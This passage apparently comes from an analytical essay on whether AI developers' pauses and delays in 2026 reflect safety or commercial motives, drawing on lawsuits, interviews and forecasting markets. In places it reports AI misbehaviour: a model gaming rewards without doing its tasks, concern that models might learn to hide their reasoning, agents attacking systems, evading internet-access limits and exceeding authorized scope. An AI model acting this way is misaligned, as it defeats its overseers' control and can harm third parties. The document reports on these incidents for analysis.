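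The same post describes earlier steps, which are more revealing because Anthropic took them before the incidents and mostly out of public view. In February it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model began earning rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* dates the start of the reassignments to early April, so the July incidents cannot have caused them.

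A profit-minded company and a safety-minded one should behave most differently when nobody is watching. But much of this work also makes commercial sense. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and anyone who stole the weights of Mythos Preview would have taken something very valuable. Profit is a weaker explanation for fixing one of the faults. Some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because models might learn to hide how they really reason. Few customers would have noticed, yet the company built safeguards against it during the freeze. This is modest evidence of a safety motive, and it comes from Anthropic's own account.

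### A call to slow down together

In August, each company had decided for itself what to stop. On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a group of AI agents could go wrong. He worried that a more capable group with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

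Amodei proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits with their governments' help, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, letting in evaluators. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A self-interested company could say the same, since no company loses its place if all slow down equally.

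Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to bring in evaluators, but did not promise a slower pace. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay too. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would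 need.

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, hidden progress can undermine pacing. What Musk described would add to hidden progress, so it could make joint pacing harder.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay helped his argument that companies can manage safety themselves. But the model may also have been behind schedule or too weak to compete. One way to check would be to compare the version Meta held back with the one it later released. If Meta spent the time on safeguards, the later version should be much harder to misuse and only slightly better at ordinary tasks.

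### OpenAI stops again

By September 25, four weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI had announced a wider pause. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and any other use of the company's most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Gray Swan's tests, mentioned earlier, included a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently continued developing this line of models, although that does not show when the pause ended.

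The timing suggests that OpenAI had trusted its August safeguards too much. On September 1, it had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to compromise the surrounding systems, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. Overconfidence or competition from Anthropic and Google could explain an early restart. To tell which, an investigator would need OpenAI's conditions for restarting and the date it wrote them down. If the large run met every condition, OpenAI probably misjudged the danger, but if managers waived one because a rival's launch was close, competition is the better explanation.

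Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Within days, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation.

In this case, safety and readiness for sale are nearly the same thing, because businesses would not want to buy an agent that ignores the limits they set, and they might sue if it did damage. A company that cared only about sales would therefore also have shelved the model. But it would have had no reason to stop its own engineers from using it, as long as the model was useful and any accidents stayed inside the company. How freely OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6.1 Astra after the decision would be better evidence of the company's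 motive than the decision itself.

GPT-6.1 Sol also made the decision less costly for OpenAI, which gave up little revenue if the model satisfied most of the customers waiting for Astra. OpenRouter's data could show how many of its users moved to Claude or Gemini that October.

### Six weeks before a training run

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed his first essay with proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken alone. The most costly was delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and make its models behave more reliably as intended. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety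 and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic said it would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but in Gan's model it changes the odds of winning by only about 11%. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

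Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. But it also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on October 26, among the business risks in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

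The share offering is a possible motive, because a reputation for caution may attract investors. Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) made a similar point in June, when the company called for an industry slowdown days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering. Tech Trenches finds that each of Anthropic's warnings that year came close to a product launch or a step toward the listing.

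Such events were so frequent that the pattern proves little. Between September 12 and November 30, Anthropic released models on September 22 and November 9, published its prospectus on October 26 and listed on November 19. Of those 80 days, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of these events. Even if Amodei had picked his dates at random, they would probably have looked deliberately timed.

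The share price doesn't settle the question either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, cites Reuters as reporting that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. A better test begins in January, when Anthropic will already have the money from the offering. A start that month would fit every motive, but if Anthropic finds its security inadequate and waits another three months while Google pulls ahead, neither the offering nor a minor scheduling problem will explain the delay well.

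Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The incentive models predict that a company will wait less time voluntarily than it wants the law to require of everyone, because waiting puts it behind unless its rivals wait too. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a first step, which would also explain why the wait is short. If competition is the reason, Anthropic should lengthen its own wait soon after a major rival adopts one.

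Meanwhile, on November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The group, METR, estimated a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed for well-defined tasks, according to Tech Trenches. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. At the low end of METR's range, they would bring as much as about 60 weeks. Anthropic could therefore have accepted a real loss by delaying its next model and still have advanced faster than before.

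The critic Nathan Calvin listed what Anthropic was doing to go faster, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes Amodei's reply, which listed sacrifices such as delaying Mythos and supporting export controls. Zvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Calvin and Amodei could each build a strong case by choosing examples. A fairer count would start with a rule, such as including every decision that moved a training run or a release by at least two weeks in either direction.

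### What rivals did in return

| Date in 2026 | Pause or delay | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| By September 25 | Wider pause at OpenAI | |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic); Gemini 4 Argon announced (Google) |
| Mid-October to November 18 | Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay in pretraining (October 26) | Four Gemini 4 models (Google) |
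| November 9 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| November 30 | Amodei gives details of the delay | |

Launches around OpenAI's September pause give no sign that its rivals slowed down, but they are also poor evidence that anyone sped up. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced the pause. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came out so soon after the announcement that their developers must have built them before it. At most, a rival could have moved a launch by a few days.

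Google's later releases look more like acceleration. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The site mostly relays other people's reporting, so its count needs checking. Google may also have planned all four before September. A response to OpenAI's pause would first affect which training runs Google chose to start that autumn, and would reach its releases only in 2027.

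Anthropic's behaviour fits the simple race model less well. Under that model, a company that wants to win should keep training to get ahead when a leading competitor stops. But by October 26, about a month after OpenAI's wider pause, Anthropic had decided to delay its own next run. This is roughly consistent with mutual restraint, since a firm loses less ground by pausing when its competitor has also paused. However, Anthropic gave its own security as the reason, and it might have waited whatever OpenAI did. Planning documents that discuss OpenAI's pause would support the mutual restraint explanation, while evidence that Anthropic made the decision before September 20 would rule it out.

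The pauses of 2026 could also have been a first test of Gan's prediction that when one lab slows down alone, the others slow down a little. But no developer published the figures on computing power that the test required.

Caution spread between companies in one documented case. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look through its own tests, where it found the incidents that led to its August pauses. Anthropic may have been following a rival or reacting to new evidence of danger. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players seemed to follow their rivals and hardly reacted to new evidence of danger. Anthropic had both a rival's example and new evidence, so this case can't show which mattered more. A clearer example of following would be a company that paused after a rival's accident even though its own tests had found nothing wrong.

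A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Tech Trenches notes that they named no threshold, no timetable and no body to enforce the limits, so OpenAI could endorse the idea without changing any plans.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators more easily than any of the pauses. Anthropic made the promise on September 12. On October 15, it announced that six people from METR had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

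Publication terms were difficult to agree on. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Anthropic became more open during the talks. It now has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what the company removed.

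Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, for example, is reviewing only one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts.

In November, METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. The finding is the best sign so far that the arrangement has some force, because it embarrassed a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. According to Tech Trenches, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi called the promise excellent but wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company.

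OpenAI was slower. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic as a promise. By November, OpenAI had evaluators whom Zvi called "somewhat embedded". Both companies let evaluators in fairly quickly but resisted sharing trade secrets, which could help a competitor, as the incentive models predict. OpenAI's copying also fits the idea of a race to the top, which Amodei says he tries to encourage. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, OpenAI should widen its evaluators' access after losing candidates over it, and recruiters' records could show whether it does.

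METR's report also gave Anthropic's rivals information that they could not have learned from Anthropic's products, as Fudenberg and Koh hoped such evaluators would. Google might conclude that both companies need to slow down, or that it has less time than it thought. METR could settle the simplest dispute about Anthropic's delay by publishing the original and actual start dates for pretraining, and the security conditions that Anthropic had met by the actual date.

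## Internal documents, testimony and stated motives

The dates of Anthropic's delayed training run would show how long the company waited, but finding out why would still require a record of how its managers decided. Lawsuits, leaks and interviews have produced a few such records about AI companies, most of them about OpenAI.

### Following a decision step by step

Political scientists use process tracing to study how a single decision was made. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as a search for evidence, often arranged chronologically, that helps distinguish between explanations.

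Suppose a developer cuts a safety test from six weeks to two, and an analyst suspects that competition was the cause. The decision should then have gone through four steps, and each could leave a trace:

1. Managers learned that a rival was about to release a comparable model.
2. Somebody proposed a shorter test and gave the rival as the reason.
3. The people with authority weighed the added risk against the cost of coming second.
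4. They replaced an existing schedule with a shorter one.

Collier sorts evidence by how much it can prove. In a hoop test, an explanation has to fit a certain fact or be abandoned. If the managers heard about the rival's model only after they had cut the test, that model did not cause the cut. Passing the hoop test proves little here, because managers nearly always know what their rivals are doing. A smoking gun, such as minutes quoting the head of research as saying that the company would run all six weeks if Google weren't about to launch, would nearly settle the question. The lack of such a quote means little, because people rarely write these things down.

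Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sentence turns up in 20% of cases where competition caused the cut and in 1% of the others. Finding it multiplies the odds that competition was the cause by 20, but failing to find it lowers them by only about 20%. Most of the documents that have come out of AI companies are weaker evidence than this. Collier calls such evidence "straws in the wind", which shift the odds slightly.

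### A company to beat Google

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The case made years of private messages public.

In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would probably happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Fortune (2024) reported, from emails OpenAI had published, that when Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion because the smaller sum would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. In December 2015, Altman expected DeepMind to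 make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked Musk whether he objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk testified at the trial that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

These documents are about as strong as evidence gets that fear of Google shaped the founding of OpenAI. The founders named the rival, considered whether anyone could stop the technology, and set their budget and salaries with the rival in mind. But most incentive models assume both competition and self-interest, and the documents support only the first, since a nonprofit is an odd choice for people who want to get rich. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes risks because it dislikes the prospect of a rival winning, whatever the reason, so people who sincerely distrust Google can race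 as hard as people who want its profits.

Altman's private email may also have been meant to persuade, since he was writing to a rich man whose help he wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the jury he traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist". If Altman knew about that argument, he had a good reason to mention Google, whatever he himself thought.

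### Money and control

In January 2026 Musk posted lines from the diary of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. In them, Brockman wrote of a chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that Musk had cherry-picked the lines, which were about whether to accept Musk's "draconian terms", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The diary is strong evidence that Brockman thought about becoming very rich. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI set up a commercial arm for that reason, because a person can want a billion dollars and also believe, correctly, that the organisation needs investors.

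OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had made a binding promise to remain purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI costs billions in computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Musk said he had never objected to a small commercial arm with capped profits, as long as it did not come to dominate the charity. But in early 2018 he had proposed taking control himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

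Musk's and OpenAI's accounts are both incentive models, and both predict a commercial arm. In Musk's account, the founders wanted personal wealth, while in OpenAI's they needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. The accounts differ on what the founders would have done if offered enough money without having to give up shares, so records of offers from donors or governments could help test them. Evidence that the founders turned down large gifts in favour of investors would strongly support Musk's account.

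On May 18, 2026, after about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict as her own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case ended before jurors could weigh whether the founders had broken promises to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI's motives were good or that Musk was right. Musk said he would appeal.

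OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit a tactic to slow a competitor, since Musk now owns xAI, and Musk denied this, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Private texts from February 2023 offer slight evidence about his motive. When Altman complained that Musk's public attacks hurt, Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk founded xAI that same year. Doing so could be hypocrisy, but it also follows the reasoning of Altman's 2015 email, with OpenAI in Google's place.

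Musk and OpenAI, who are opponents in this case, chose most of what the public has seen from it. Musk picked the diary lines, and OpenAI published emails that made Musk look keen on money and control. Court orders can force out documents that neither side would have volunteered, which makes those documents better evidence than a company's blog, but they are still not a random sample of what the founders wrote. The documents cited here are also about who should build and own AI. None is about shortening a safety test, the kind of decision that incentive models are mostly about.

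### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's structure was meant to protect its decisions from the profit motive. A nonprofit board controlled the company, owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors did so, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

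The evidence is mixed on whether the directors dismissed Altman because they thought OpenAI was moving too fast, as many people assumed. The new board commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a breakdown in trust and not a dispute about safety or the pace of development, according to the summary that OpenAI issued in March 2024. OpenAI did not publish the full review. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Directors who cannot trust what they are told about safety have a safety concern, but they do not necessarily think that the company is moving too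 fast.

Altman had also quarrelled with Toner over a CSET report she co-wrote, which interpreted Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model as a costly signal. He thought the report damaged OpenAI. He evidently believed that a reputation for restraint was worth something to a competitor.

When executives warned that the dismissal could destroy the company, Toner reportedly replied that this would be consistent with its mission. No model of a profit-seeking firm predicts that answer from a director with the power to act on it. The board still gave way within days. Perhaps the directors were less willing to lose the company than they had thought. But directors who cared only about safety also had a reason to back down, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work outside the board's control.

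The employees' motives for signing the letter are also unclear. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. But they may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at a board that explained so little. An investigator would normally compare employees who held many shares with those who held few, but more than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves few non-signers for the comparison.

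An analyst who treated OpenAI as an ordinary profit-seeking company would have predicted the result correctly, but that model leaves out the reason for it. Although the directors had the legal authority, the staff and Microsoft could take the work elsewhere. To predict the next conflict of this kind, an analyst would need to know who can leave and what they can take with them.

### Refusing the Pentagon

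Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the reverse case, in which a developer kept a restriction even though doing so hurt it. In 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei publicly gave his reasons on February 26, 2026. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person in control, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the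 Defense Department almost immediately.

Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic little. Transformer reported in January that the company's annualized revenue had passed $9 billion, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have been about 2% of sales. The label was a far bigger danger because it could drive away other customers, and the department had threatened it before Amodei published his refusal. Anthropic had also had some warning. According to Transformer, Hegseth was reportedly thinking of Anthropic when he complained in January about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". If Anthropic had entered the quarrel by accident, it had weeks in which it could have backed down.

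Good publicity followed, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Somebody who believes that Anthropic acts only for profit could say that this was the plan. For that explanation to pass a hoop test, somebody at Anthropic must have expected before February 26 that the refusal would bring in more than it lost. A forecast or board paper recording that expectation would be a smoking gun. Until one turns up, the downloads show that the refusal was rewarded, but not that Anthropic refused in order to get the reward.

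In the same week, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. That decision contradicts a model in which the company always keeps its promises, while the company's other decision that week is hard to explain if it always puts revenue first. Anthropic may give up revenue more readily than its competitive position, but this explanation was formed after the fact, and the six-week training delay that autumn is already evidence against it.

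### Asking people who watch the companies

Few decisions end in a lawsuit or a public quarrel, so researchers have also used interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, studied regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation toward its own interest and against the public's. In January and February 2024 Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with academics and other researchers; and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. Two colleagues then independently sorted the transcripts by theme.

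In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important means of influence. This included telling officials that regulation would make the US lose an "AI arms race" with China, or offering a company's own safety policy as the template for a law. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy had already been captured.

The interviews count somewhat against the popular theory that large developers ask for regulation because strict rules would shut out smaller competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews discussed using policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that it mattered. One said that AI companies had yet to make their products profitable, and the other that rules hardly add a barrier when a training run costs a billion dollars. The experts worried more that companies would get weak rules or none. This evidence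 applies to early 2024, and companies have much more revenue to protect now.

Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so their evidence about motives is the opinion of outside experts. The experts disagreed about why a company would support regulation. One thought that some firms sincerely put public health and safety first, while another thought that large firms want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to bear the same costs. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy before asking which mattered, which may have raised the counts for some of them.

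Wei and colleagues also offer evidence beyond opinion, citing press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Private lobbying does not improve a company's public image, so it is better evidence of what the company wants than a speech. Comparing companies' public and private positions on the same bills would tell us more about their motives than more interviews with observers.

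In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead examined news articles about large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They counted 249 instances, and one of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. Both studies therefore suggest that companies exert much of their influence by shaping how officials see the subject. But a search for capture in news articles is bound to reflect what reporters considered worth exposing, and it is poorly suited to finding cases where a company sincerely asked for a stricter rule.

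### What two chief executives said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether, if every other big AI company were willing, he would advocate a pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards, according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

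Amodei is often presented as having agreed with Hassabis, but the two remarks come from different sessions. Fudenberg and Koh's July paper quotes Amodei as agreeing: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." This was a reply to the editor of *The Economist*, who had suggested that everyone should hope for AI to take a little longer, not to a question about a pause. Transformer attributes the reply to Amodei, while the machine-made transcript of the World Economic Forum attributes it to Hassabis.

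Amodei said in that session that he preferred Hassabis's slower forecast and wished there were five to ten years left. The editor remarked that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

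Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma. It might instead be a coordination problem, in which each lab is content to pause as long as the other does. The payoffs used earlier for Askell and colleagues' inequality show how little separates the two:

| One lab's payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 3 | 3 |
| It races while the other pauses | 4 | 2 |
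| Both labs race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In both columns a joint pause is worth 3 and a joint race is worth 1, so a lab in either situation would advocate a pause for everybody. We therefore can't infer from Hassabis's answer which column he is in. The columns differ only in the second row, where a lab's rivals have already stopped and it could carry on without being caught. Nobody asked him whether he would stop too in that case.

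Policy depends on which game the labs are playing. In a coordination problem, labs need reliable news that the others have stopped, and in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty for cheating. Amodei seems to see a prisoner's dilemma with China, since he asked for something enforceable. He seems to see a coordination problem with Google, or at least to count it among rivals he expects to deal with for years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two labs face a coordination problem only if the danger is large compared with the profit from further progress, so two executives who disagree about the danger could also disagree about which game they are playing.

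Such statements may also be strategic. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in the same blog post, called Hassabis's statement "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the others to agree. The leading developer also gains from a pause that keeps everyone in their current position, and Hassabis told the Davos audience that Google had got back to the top of the leaderboards. By his own account, though, he has long wanted scientists to finish the work together in an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. If he argued for this while Google was behind, a wish to preserve its lead does little to explain his position. In June he was still worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the labs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

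Amodei's remark is easier to compare with what his company did later. In January he explained why the company could not slow down, but by the end of the year it had delayed a training run by six weeks without any agreement. Either his view of the danger had changed, as he wrote in September, or the company had always been freer to slow down than he suggested.

### The employees' letter

Hassabis also runs only one part of Google. He can advocate a pause, but Google's management and board have a say in whether it happens. In his other Davos session, with Amodei, he spoke with satisfaction of "shipping our models more and more quickly". Anyone building an incentive model that gives Google a single goal has to decide which of these remarks to treat as evidence of that goal.

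The staff may want something different. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter called on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed for a slower pace, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told the magazine that "they don't want a pause". He said they were concerned about where the technology was going, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. It would therefore be wrong to count the signatures as support for a pause.

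Signing is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. OpenAI's staff were able to bring back their chief executive in 2023, under whom their shares had become valuable, because they were ready to leave together. Researchers who threatened to leave unless their employer slowed down would have the same power, and a company that kept racing would then lose some of the people it needs to race. Most formal models leave out this loss. To test whether it occurs, one could calculate what proportion of each company's researchers signed and check whether the companies with the highest proportions were the ones that later slowed down or lost staff.

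## How incentive-based forecasts have turned out

A few people have recorded predictions about what AI developers would do, sometimes with probabilities, and some of the deadlines have now passed.

### Rules for a fair record

A forecast belongs in the record if it has a date and names a decision that outsiders can observe, such as a pause, a release or a change of policy. Its author should also have derived it from what a developer stands to gain or lose. "OpenAI will buy more chips next year" doesn't require a theory of incentives, because anyone could predict it by extending last year's trend.

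A poll from November 2020 shows the problems that arise without these rules. It asked people who follow AI risk whether there would be an "arms race dynamic" before artificial general intelligence. The definition required at least two companies, projects or countries to be within two years of each other's technology, "competing and not collaborating", two years before someone builds a superintelligent system. Nobody can settle the question until such a system exists. The question is also about the state of an industry rather than anything a company would decide.

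The record also needs a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could follow without a theory. According to MTS Live's newsletter post *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI had never unilaterally paused training over safety in its ten-year history before August 2026. A common rule for rare events adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. With no pauses in ten years, it gives a chance of 1/12, or about 8%, for the following year. The post also says that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse and delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. If both count as held-back releases, the same rule gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of another in the following year, so a forecaster who beats one baseline may not beat the other.

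Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a developer pauses, someone who gave 90% to "no developer will pause this year" scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If no developer pauses, they score 0.01 and 0.16 respectively. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

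The worse forecaster can get the better score in a single year. Suppose a developer pauses in one year out of five on average. Over many years, someone who always gives a 90% chance of no pause will average a Brier score of 0.17, slightly better than the 0.20 of someone who always says 60% (lower is better). In a year with a pause, though, the first forecaster scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.36.

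### Bets on a pause

Metaculus is a website where users submit probabilities for future events. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce, before 2026, a safety pause covering all training runs above a certain size. In mid-2025 the forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance. None of the three announced one, so the forecast has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0006. Also on Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether the same companies would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. None of them did.

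Bettors did much worse on a broader question. The *AIPAUSE* contract on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind "have paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In early June 2026, Solflare's page for the same market, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed a 13% chance that this would happen before 2027. Two months later, OpenAI stopped part of its training, citing safety. That should count under the contract's wording, in which case the 13% forecast would score 0.76.

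A pause may even have happened before June. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments that April but disclosed the freeze only in August. That freeze may or may not count as a pause in research. If it does, traders were giving a 13% chance to something that had already happened. The market also relies on *The New York Times* to verify a pause, so in practice people were betting on what companies would admit and reporters would notice.

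Traders had complained that the question was subjective, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. A company with that rule will probably pause something every year, so asking the question again would now be close to useless.

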